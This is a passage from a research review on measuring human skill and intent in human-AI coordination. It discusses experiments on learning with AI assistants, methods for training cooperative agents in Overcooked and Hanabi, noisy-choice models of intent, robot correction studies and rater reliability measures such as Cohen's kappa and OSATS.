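The difference in final times is clearer. The low-cost group took longer than either of the other groups (*p* ≤ 0.01), with no clear difference in accuracy. The high-cost group was slightly faster than people who never had AI, so access to AI didn't always leave people slower.

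More important for measuring skill, people who had used the AI did worse in the last phase, on average, than people who had performed equally well in the middle phase without it. Wu and colleagues predicted last-phase performance from middle-phase performance. Their predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used the AI and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. The gap of 0.37 is about a tenth of the typical final rate. However, people chose whether to ask for help, and those who asked may have been struggling already.

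The number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working on a puzzle before asking predicted it slightly. Two people who each ask for help five times may be using it differently if one asks immediately and the other asks only after getting stuck.

### Learning to program with AI

A similar experiment with programmers found a clearer effect on knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

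| | With AI | Without AI | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes | 0.391 |
| Average quiz score | about 50% | about 65% | 0.010 |

The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher than the AI group on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 15 percentage points. (The paper and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, both put it at 17%.) If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them alone.

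Completion times probably understate how much the AI helped, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. An employer who judged people by finished tasks would have rated the AI group slightly higher, even though it had learned less.

Completion time was also a poor guide to knowledge within the AI group. The researchers watched session recordings and sorted most participants by how they used the assistant.

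| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
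| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took as long as those who gradually handed their work over to it, but scored 30 percentage points higher. Each row of the table covers only two to seven people, so the exact figures mean little. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who scored higher may have known more from the start. Still, the table shows that completion time can reveal little about a person's skill when an AI may have done the work.

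In other tasks, AI saves much more time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students, in which those with AI spent 5.9 minutes on one task, compared with 11.4 for those without it. When the students then tried to recall a line of the code they had just submitted, only 48% of the AI group did so accurately, compared with 85% of the others. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall even part of a line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line of code is a narrow test, but students without AI also did better on the retention quiz as a whole.

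Access to AI can improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but when the researchers excluded rule-breakers, the benefit was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations.

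Work done with AI can be a poor measure of a person's skill, whether AI helps or harms learning. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17% lower than students who had never had an AI tutor. Students who had received hints scored about the same as those who had never had one.

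Coordination researchers could borrow this approach by giving people a solo round before and after the team games. If a player's team score rises but their solo score doesn't, they may have learned to work well with that AI or may have learned to leave the work to it. A few games with a weaker AI would help distinguish the two, because a player who had relied on the AI would have much more to do.

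## Training stage as a stand-in for human skill

Training takes more games than people can play, so researchers train most AI partners with artificial teammates and have to decide how skilled those teammates should be. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion time steps, which would take a person 19 years of non-stop play at five steps a second.

The simplest way to give an agent a teammate is to train it with a copy of itself, a method called *self-play*. Copies that learn together often settle on habits that others don't share. Two cooks who meet head-on, for example, can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that has only trained with copies that keep left will repeatedly bump into a person who keeps right.

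### How Fictitious Co-Play works

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent practises with many different partners. It has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each with a different random seed, which sets the network's starting values. Because the agents learn separately, they develop different habits.
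2. Save three checkpoints of each agent: before any training, when its score reaches half of its final level, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze the partners, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from the 96.

The new agent has to adapt because its partners can't. The extra checkpoints require no additional training, since every agent passes through those stages anyway. Strouse and colleagues treat the untrained copy as a low-skilled partner, the halfway copy as an average one, and the finished copy as an expert.

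### Does a half-trained agent play like a beginner?

These labels depend on the assumption that a partly trained agent makes the same kinds of mistakes as a less skilled person, which seems doubtful. The "low-skilled" partner is a network that has learned nothing, so its actions are unrelated to cooking. A human beginner has usually read the instructions and played a practice round, and knows that the soup has to be served.

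Suppose Mia is new to the game. She knows the recipe but takes twice as long as an expert on every step. A partly trained agent moves at full speed and fills the pots quickly, but hasn't learned to serve. A good teammate would give Mia short trips and let her finish what she has started, but would serve every soup the agent cooks.

An AI that had practised only with the agent might treat Mia the same way and take each soup while she was still walking to the pot with a dish. The log would then record no deliveries by Mia, and a researcher who counted deliveries might conclude that she couldn't serve.

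These kinds of weakness can produce the same score. If Mia makes five soups in the time an expert makes ten, she gets the same score as an agent that works at full speed but leaves half of its soups in the pot.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, make a related criticism, calling checkpoints "transient artefacts of under-trained networks". They instead train practice partners fully and give them human limits. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Each practice partner sees the craft about a tenth of a second late, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and misses small changes in speed and tilt.

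To check whether these limits make agents play more like people, the researchers had 20 people new to the game play it alone, and compared them with 45 limited and 45 unlimited agents. People fired the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, the limited agents 1.6 times and the unlimited agents 6.1 times. The limited agents were closer to people than the unlimited agents were on 15 of 22 features of play. But by the researchers' measure of distance, the limited agents were still about 3.5 times as far from the people as two random halves of the human group were from each other.

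The study didn't compare checkpoints with people, so it doesn't test the criticism directly. Slow reactions also represent only one kind of weak player, so a fully trained agent with a delay may resemble Mia, but it won't resemble someone who has misunderstood the rules. It isn't yet clear that the limits produce better teammates. Agents that had practised with limited partners did about as well as Fictitious Co-Play agents when both played with the same unfamiliar AI partners, and a study with 100 people is still to come.

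Some researchers already slow their agents down for tests with people. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports an Overcooked experiment with 119 people in which the AI could act only about as often as an average player. Practice partners could have the same limit, but an average player's speed would still be too fast to represent Mia.

### Why checkpoints can help anyway

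A varied set of practice partners may be useful even if none of them plays like a person. Strouse and colleagues tested what each kind of variety adds. The table shows the average number of dishes the new agent and its partner delivered per game across five kitchens.

| The new agent practised with | Playing with a human model | Playing with skilled AI agents | Playing with untrained AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
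| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents and earlier checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |

Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped, but adding checkpoints helped much more. A small network doesn't plausibly represent a particular kind of person, so variety can help even when it isn't realistic.

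One reason may be that an agent learns to work alone when it practises with useless partners. With untrained partners, who can't have contributed much, the agent that had practised with checkpoints made 77% as many deliveries as it did with skilled partners, compared with 14% for the agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. Being able to make deliveries without much help is valuable, but it isn't the same as adjusting to a partner's skill.

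In the 2021 study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher on average than teams with agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Leaving out the earlier checkpoints clearly lowered the scores.

However, these results are averages over all participants. If early checkpoints stand for unskilled people, including them should help most when the human partner is unskilled. A researcher could test this by measuring each person's skill in a solo round first, then comparing the benefit for weak and strong players.

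Training with a large set of partners can still leave gaps in an agent's abilities. In tests by Biswas and colleagues, two agents ignored every onion passed to them. One of them, FCP, was trained with this method. The other, HSP, was trained with partners that had hidden preferences for certain actions.

### Two recent methods

Researchers still use checkpoints to represent skill. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo describe a method called IAD in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) and a similar one, PASD, in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*. Both train an agent to switch between five or six patterns of behaviour, depending on what its partner is doing. IAD rewards the agent for making the patterns clearly different. PASD also rewards it for keeping each pattern consistent across different partners.

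Both papers report that human-AI teams earned 22% to 47% more than human-AI teams using HiPT, an earlier method. The table gives the average scores from the PASD paper, with the gains recalculated.

| Kitchen | HiPT | PASD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80.00 | 118.18 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.36 | 198.18 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46.0 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 62.5 | 56% |
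| Forced Coordination | 20.0 | 35.0 | 75% |

The gains run from 30% to 75%, which doesn't match the range in the text. More worryingly, the IAD paper gives the same ten scores, rounded to whole numbers. The PASD study recruited 25 people and analysed 19, while the IAD study recruited 30 and analysed 24. If the researchers reused their HiPT results, that would explain half the matches, but not why two different agents got identical scores in all five kitchens.

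The number of games is also unclear. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, an average score of 118.18 fits 65 soups in 11 games, but 19 games could not produce it. Perhaps only some participants played in each kitchen. It would be unwise to rely on the human results of either study until someone checks the raw data.

Neither paper reports any measure of the participants' skill or experience. So even if the gains are real, they don't show that the agents adapt to human skill, because the gains could come from agents that are just better at making soup.

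The tests with artificial partners suggest that a partner's training stage sometimes hardly affects the team's score. Both papers report how much the score varied between early, middle and finished partners. For a Fictitious Co-Play agent in Cramped Room, the average score was 137.7 and the standard deviation across the three stages was only 1.0. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, the average was 36.7 and the standard deviation 14.4. The most likely explanation is that the agent did most of the work itself in Cramped Room, so it had little need to respond to its partner's skill.

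PASD's training rules may encourage this. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the agent lost 20 points in training whenever its partner delivered a soup. This penalty gives the agent an incentive to deliver soups itself, so a person who plays with it may deliver very few, however skilled they are.

### Partners built from human data

Researchers can also build practice partners from recordings of people. Carroll and colleagues used the simplest kind of human model. Its errors should be more human than a checkpoint's, but a single model blends all the players it is trained on. If half of them go round the kitchen clockwise and half go anticlockwise, the model may stall between the two routes. It also blends strong and weak players into one level of skill. Carroll and colleagues had already removed the weakest pairs from their data.

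*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) presents GAMMA, a method meant to preserve the differences between players. One network compresses a recorded game into a code of 16 numbers. A second network uses the code and the player's actions so far to predict the player's next action. The two learn together, so the code comes to hold whatever makes the predictions more accurate.

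A researcher can then choose 16 new numbers, and the second network will play as a partner who may not match anyone in the recordings. The new agent plays with a different partner of this kind in every game. The recordings can come from people, AI agents or both, and the researcher can choose codes close to those of real people.

Liang and colleagues tested the results with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version where players can make either onion or tomato soup. The table gives the average team scores for some of their agents.

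| The new agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play partners | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA partners based on those | 58 | 65 |
| A human model | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA partners based on human games | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA partners based on AI and human games | 91 | 93 |

GAMMA usually helped, though in the harder kitchen its best score (93) wasn't clearly different from the score with a plain human model (85). The human model also did at least twice as well as Fictitious Co-Play, which reverses the 2021 result. The amount of data may explain the reversal. Strouse and colleagues used 32 self-play agents but trained each human model on half of the five human games for its kitchen. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents and had 15 human games for Counter Circuit.

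More human data is available for the card game Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained models of human players on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website for enthusiasts. Other researchers can test their agents with these models online through the AH2AC2 challenge.

Imitation alone didn't work well. When copies of the imitating models played together, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in 66% to 76% of three-player games. The lowest score in the 3,079 human games that the researchers released was 13 out of 25. Like checkpoints, these poor imitations of good players didn't play the way weak people do.

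Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the models further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. Zero scores fell to at most 0.34% of games. The two-player models still predicted 63% of the moves in unseen human games, compared with 66% and 71% before the extra training. They also gave hints about as often as people do.

A Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 14.0 points with the two-player models, even though it had practised with 144 checkpoints. The best agent averaged 21.0, also without using human data. The researchers trained the Fictitious Co-Play agent only once, so this may have been an unlucky run. Still, the result suggests that a varied set of checkpoints isn't enough in a game that depends on understanding a partner's hints.

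The Hanabi models can't stand in for unskilled partners, because everyone in the data followed a shared family of conventions and the median score in the released games was 24 out of 25. Dizdarević and colleagues leave the most direct check, having people play with the models, to future work.

### Does a hidden code track skill?

Liang and colleagues suggest that GAMMA's code may represent a partner's style, skill level and reaction speed, but they don't compare it with any measure of skill. The code may hold little information about skill, because training favours whatever best predicts the next action, and a player's route around the counter might predict that better than how good the player is. If the code did capture skill, researchers could use it both to simulate beginners and to measure people's skill.

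Their own study could provide a first check. About half of the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked, and scores rose as people played more rounds. A researcher could calculate a code for each game and see whether the codes distinguish new players from experienced ones. If they do, a beginner's code should also move closer to experienced players' codes as the beginner practises.

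Zhang and colleagues compared a hidden code with people's experience and found the loose match described earlier. They trained their classifier only on AI partners, and it can only label a player as early, middle or late in training. It has to put Mia into one of these groups even if she plays like none of them.

The same study found that the agent predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled people are easier to predict. They may be right, but the score is the team's, so a game may also go well because the agent happens to predict its partner correctly. A better test would be to have people play alone first, then check whether the code predicts their solo scores more accurately than a simple count of their moves.

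## Reading intent from actions and timing

To adapt to a person, an AI partner needs to know what the person is trying to do and how good they are at it. A person's *intent* is the goal or preference that their actions serve. Suppose Leo never touches the pot in a cooking game. He may not know how to use it, or he may be leaving it to his partner while he fetches dishes. The log contains no pot actions in either case, but the difference matters once the partner is busy elsewhere, because Leo can take over only if he knows how to use the pot.

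A solo round would help, because Leo would have no partner to leave the pot to. Researchers can also try to infer intent from signals that a computer records anyway:

- The next object a player touches. Someone who picks up a dish is probably about to serve.
- Counts of event types. A player who has picked up ten tomatoes and no onions may want to make tomato soup.
- The direction and speed of movement.
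- The moment at which a person corrects a robot, which suggests that the robot was about to do something unwanted.

All of these also depend on skill. A beginner may pick up a dish by pressing the wrong key, and someone with slow reactions will correct a robot late.

### The noisy-choice model

Researchers often link actions to goals with a model in which people tend to choose what serves their goal best but sometimes make mistakes. The chance that a person takes an action *a* is proportional to

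exp(β × V(*a*)),

where V(*a*) is the action's value under the person's goal and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions. If β is 0, the person acts at random. If β is very large, the person almost always picks the best action. In a game, β stands for skill, though it also reflects attention and effort.

With two options, the chance of choosing the better one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β × gap)),

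where the gap is the difference in value between them. This is the same curve as in the equation for test accuracy given earlier. Mistakes are more common when the gap is small, so the model expects people to slip more often when little is at stake.

Suppose Leo takes a tomato instead of an onion 73% of the time. That fits β = 1 and a gap of 1, but also many other pairs of values.

| Consistency (β) | Value gap | Chance of taking a tomato |
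|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |

Leo may be a careful player who mildly prefers tomatoes or a clumsy one who strongly prefers them. A partner could reasonably steer the careful player towards onion soup if that earned more points, but the clumsy player would probably rather have help with the tomatoes.

Watching Leo for longer would confirm the 73% but wouldn't show which row is right, because only the product of β and the gap affects his choices. Adding a third ingredient would show how his preferences compare with one another, but doubling all the gaps and halving β would still leave his choices unchanged. Comparisons between people have the same problem. If another player takes tomatoes 88% of the time, that player may prefer tomatoes twice as strongly as Leo does or be twice as consistent.

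### Measuring consistency with a known goal

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that train AI systems on people's judgments, notes that researchers can't identify β without a calibration task. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues describe such a task in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They give a person a known goal, record the person's choices and find the β that best fits those choices. They can then use this β to interpret the person's choices when the goal is unknown.

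For example, a researcher could give Leo a round in which the better of two options is always worth one extra point. If he picks the better option 88% of the time, his β is 2, so choosing tomatoes 73% of the time implies a gap of half a point. If he picks the better option only 73% of the time, his β is 1 and the gap is a full point.

This works only if Leo is equally consistent in both rounds. Ghosal and colleagues expect β to vary with what a person has to do, since demonstrating a task is often harder than choosing between two options. A β from a quiet solo round may therefore be too high for a crowded kitchen.

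Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the AI partner starts by giving equal probability to two goals, tomato soup and onion soup, with a gap of 1 for each goal. Leo wants tomato soup but grabs an onion by accident. With β = 1, this makes onion soup 2.7 times as likely as tomato soup. With β = 5, onion soup becomes 148 times as likely, so one slip puts nearly all the probability on the wrong goal. If β is too low, the partner just needs more evidence. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues where the simulated people made many mistakes, fitting β to about 20 calibration responses gave much better estimates of people's goals than assuming β = 1.

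Many researchers nevertheless use a fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard approach when training AI on people's preferences, but proposes a lower β for judgments that are likely to be unreliable. Researchers could similarly lower β in a game when two cooks are in each other's way.

A few mistakes can make a person's preferences easier to infer. If Leo always took tomatoes, we would know that he preferred them but not by how much. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some cases a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about their goal, while a noisy person's choices reveal it completely. But to infer the size of a preference from the error rate, a researcher still has to know β.

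### Any goal can explain any behaviour

The noisy-choice model does at least let us infer which ingredient Leo prefers, because β can't be negative in that model. If it could, β = −1 and a gap of −1 would also give 73%. Leo would then prefer onions but be systematically bad at choosing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is simple, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever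 the reward function is.

Suppose a player leaves every finished soup in the pot. All of these explanations fit:

- The player wants points but doesn't know how to serve.
- The player wants the soup to stay in the pot, and is playing perfectly.
- The player has no preference at all and just happens to act this way.

More data can't decide between them, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

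Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "The player wants to do exactly what they did" needs hardly any more than that, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of the explanation that the player wants the exact opposite and always acts against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to describe the player's particular biases.

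Yet people infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. So the result means that every method of inferring intent relies on assumptions that behaviour alone can't confirm, but not that inferring intent is hopeless. Some of these assumptions are mild, such as that players who earn a bonus for each soup they serve don't want to leave the soup in the pot. The calibration task also assumes that Leo adopts the goal he is given.

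Knowing how a person reached a decision would also help reveal their intent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could tell which she wanted if we could see whether she had judged Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner.

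We usually can't see this, but we could watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards. We could test Leo in a similar way with a round in which his partner visibly stops using the pot. If Leo then starts cooking, he probably already knew how.

### Practising with partners who have hidden preferences

A suitable reward can explain any behaviour, which is a problem for reading intent but useful for building practice partners. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) use this fact in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), presented in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They prove that any fixed way of playing is a best strategy for some hidden reward, so an agent can meet many styles of play by practising with partners that have different hidden rewards.

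Their method has three steps:

1. Give random weights to events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Train a partner to maximise the weighted total, alongside a teammate that tries to maximise the game score. Repeat this with many sets of weights.
2. Count how often each event occurs with each partner, and keep the partners whose counts differ most.
3. Train the final agent with these partners and an equal number of partners that pursue the game score.

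The second step is necessary because different weights often produce the same behaviour. Event counts can therefore distinguish styles of play without showing what the player values.

Yu and colleagues designed the Distant Tomato kitchen to show why preferences matter. Players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away and a mixed soup earns nothing. The practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play all learned to make onion soup, and an agent trained with them put onions into pots where its partner had already started a tomato soup. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent's team averaged 278 points, while teams with three other kinds of agent averaged 16 to 23.

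The researchers then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. They preferred the HSP agent by a clear margin. The table shows second-stage results from two of the kitchens.

| Average per game | HSP | Three other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many Orders: team score | 383 | 317 to 324 |
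| Many Orders: soups the AI took from the middle pot | 5.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Distant Tomato: team score with people who favoured onions | 340 | 325 to 344 |
| Distant Tomato: wrong ingredients the AI added to a pot | 0.21 | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Distant Tomato: tomatoes the AI correctly added to a tomato soup | 1.41 | 0 |

According to Yu and colleagues' project page, the other agents in Many Orders mostly used the pot in front of them and ignored the middle one, even when the person tried to use it. Of the three kitchens with only onions, HSP clearly raised scores only in Counter Circuit.

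These results show that HSP can be a better partner, but not that it reads intent. The scripted partner's preference is known because the researchers wrote the script. With people, the agent outputs no estimate of their preference that could be checked. It may have learned only to add whatever ingredient is already in the pot, which would work even if it had not inferred what the person wants. A fairer test would be to ask people privately which soup they prefer, then see whether the agent starts helping with it before they have put anything in a pot.

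The benefits may also vary between trained copies of the agent. Yu and colleagues found that HSP was the only agent that could pass onions across the counter from either side in Counter Circuit. But the HSP agent in Biswas and colleagues' study ignored a scripted partner's onions there.

### What a correction reveals

A correction seems to be a clearer sign of intent than an ordinary action, because the person has made an effort to change what a robot is doing. Many methods assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that this isn't always true in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). Sixty people watched a robot arm place 64 shapes into holes of matching colours, and could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded 75% of the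 time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the rest.

People supervising the poor robot more often let a mistake happen, while those supervising the good robot more often made an unnecessary correction. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much. Fatigue is one possible reason, since the poor robot needed 48 corrections and the good one only 16. A method that treats silence as approval would count many of the poor robot's mistakes as actions people approved of.

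The timing of a correction may still help to show what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same kind of task. It trained a model to predict when people would step in, given the robot's path and the correct hole. To infer the goal, it then used the model to estimate how likely a correction at the observed moment would be for each possible goal location. A second model used where the person grabbed the arm and the direction in which they first moved it.

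For corrections made during the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, combining the two models located the goal better than either did alone. When corrections from the end of the path were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. By then the arm was often close to the goal, so its position was a good guide. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, usually right beside the correct hole.

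The true goal in this study is clear, because the researchers told everyone to match the colours. They used simulations, checked against a real robot, to work out exactly where a shape would drop into its hole. This makes the accuracy figures trustworthy, but it also means that the study tests only whether timing reveals a shared goal, not a private preference. The noisy-choice model wasn't enough to predict when people would step in. A model that used only the efficiency of the robot's path did worse than one that also included features such as its direction and smoothness.

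### The same push can mean different things

A person may also push a robot for reasons other than correcting its goal. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) try to distinguish five meanings a brief push can have when a person and a robot arm take apart a desktop computer together: "move this way", "keep further away", "slow down", "stop" or "go to the other target".

They measure success with an F1 score. *Precision* is the share of pushes given a label that are labeled correctly, and *recall* is the share of pushes of that kind that the method finds. F1 averages the two so that it is low if either is low, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows how the scores rose as the researchers added information.

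| Information used | F1 for the reason | F1 for the choice of target |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned speed, and the push's direction and force | 0.583 | 0.524 |
| Plus distance from the edge of the work area | 0.712 | 0.557 |
| Plus whether the push points towards either target or the edge | 0.841 | 0.891 |
| Plus the task's current state and where on the arm the person pushed | 0.904 | 0.938 |

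Using only movement and force, the method chose between the two targets barely better than a baseline that scored 0.5. It also confused "move this way" with "keep further away", because people push the arm sideways for both. Information about what was nearby helped to separate the two. Similarly, in a kitchen, we can infer little from a player walking left unless we know that the left-hand pot is ready.

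A version of the method that described pushes by fixed directions in the room scored 0.889 in familiar layouts but only 0.614 after the researchers rearranged the workspace. A version that described each push relative to the robot's own path still scored 0.871 after the change. Rules for reading movements in one kitchen may therefore not work in another.

How well these scores measure the method's ability to read intent depends on where the true labels came from, and Song and colleagues don't report who made the corrections or how they determined the intent behind each one. If people pushed the robot on instruction, the method learned to recognise deliberate signals, which may be clearer than spontaneous ones. If someone labelled the pushes afterwards by looking at the surroundings, that would partly explain why information about the surroundings helped so much.

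### Putting intentions into words

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, describe intent in sentences instead of with a fixed set of labels. They show recordings of people's play to an AI model that can interpret images, and have it write thoughts, from the player's point of view, that distinguish each recording from the others. They then train an agent to imitate the play while generating its own "inner speech", a string of numbers that represents such a thought.

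To interpret those numbers, they look up the most similar written description. They did this at four moments, 100 time steps apart, in one Cramped Room game where the player was the imitation agent rather than a person. Each time, the closest match described a player grabbing onions quickly and "prioritizing speed over precision".

The description came from a recording of human play, but no person had said that they were putting speed first. A fast, careless player may have chosen to trade accuracy for speed, or may be unskilled. The model also had to write something distinctive about every recording, so it may have turned accidental differences into intentions. The label persisted over four moments, which shows that the agent's inner speech was stable but not that it was accurate.

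With a human model as its partner, the agent averaged 152 points in Cramped Room, compared with 116 for a similar agent without inner speech. In a robot task, the real descriptions worked best, but replacing them with random numbers still gave better results than having no inner speech. Better performance is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are true. Trivedi and colleagues present inner speech as inspiration for the design and don't claim to have recovered people's actual thoughts.

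A researcher who wanted to use such descriptions as labels could privately tell half of the players to put speed first and the other half to avoid mistakes. The model would describe the recordings without information about which instruction each player received. Including beginners and experienced players in each half would show whether the model wrongly attributes a beginner's errors to a decision to hurry. The researcher could also compare the model's descriptions with the judgments of people who watch the same games and predict what each player will do next.

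## Ratings by experts and trained observers

A log can show that a player stood still for three seconds, but a person watching the game may be able to tell whether the player was lost or making room for a partner. Researchers therefore often use ratings to validate measures of skill that are easier to collect. But raters also make mistakes, which can make a measure seem more or less accurate than it is.

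### How a rating becomes a measurement

If a coach watches a game and calls a player good, that is only an opinion. To turn opinions into a measure, researchers usually take four steps:

1. Write a scale that describes what the scores mean, and train the raters to use it.
2. Hide who the player is and how much experience they have.
3. Have two or more raters score each performance separately.
4. Check how well the raters agree.

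*Skill Acquisition, Assessment, and Simulation in Minimal Access Surgery* describes common errors that untrained raters make. Some are lenient or severe with everyone, and some give nearly everyone a middling score. Others let their overall impression of a person influence their score on every item, which psychologists call the halo effect. The halo effect can make a scale look more reliable than it is, because a rater who gives a favourite high marks on every item raises Cronbach's alpha.

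Raters who sort players into categories will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each watch the same 100 players and call 80 of them skilled.

| | Rater B: skilled | Rater B: unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: skilled | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: unskilled | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 players, and each calls 80% of the players skilled. If both had assigned their labels at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 68 players, calling 64 skilled (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 unskilled (0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had called only half of the players skilled, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

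A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For ordered scores, weighted kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. For total scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between performances rather than disagreement between raters.

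### The OSATS scale for surgical skill

One of the best-known rating scales is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which a group in Toronto developed for surgical trainees. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) lists its seven items. Raters score each item from 1 to 5, with written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5. The table paraphrases the descriptions of 1 and 5.

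| Item | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Often uses too much force or causes damage | Handles tissue well throughout |
| Time and motion | Makes many unnecessary moves | Wastes no movement |
| Instrument handling | Tentative or awkward | Fluid |
| Knowledge of instruments | Often asks for the wrong one | Clearly knows what each job needs |
| Use of assistants | Places them badly or ignores them | Always uses them to best advantage |
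| Flow of operation | Often stops to work out the next step | Moves easily from step to step |
| Knowledge of the procedure | Needs instruction at most steps | Knows every part of it |

OSATS includes a "time and motion" item that gives higher scores for efficiency, so some correlation between OSATS scores and completion time is built in. A researcher could recalculate the correlation without that item to see how much of it remains.

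*Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997) reports an early test with 20 trainees, who operated on both live animals and models. Average reliability between raters ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The general ratings distinguished trainees at different levels, but checklists of the steps in each operation did not. This may be because a checklist records whether someone completed a step, not how well they did it.

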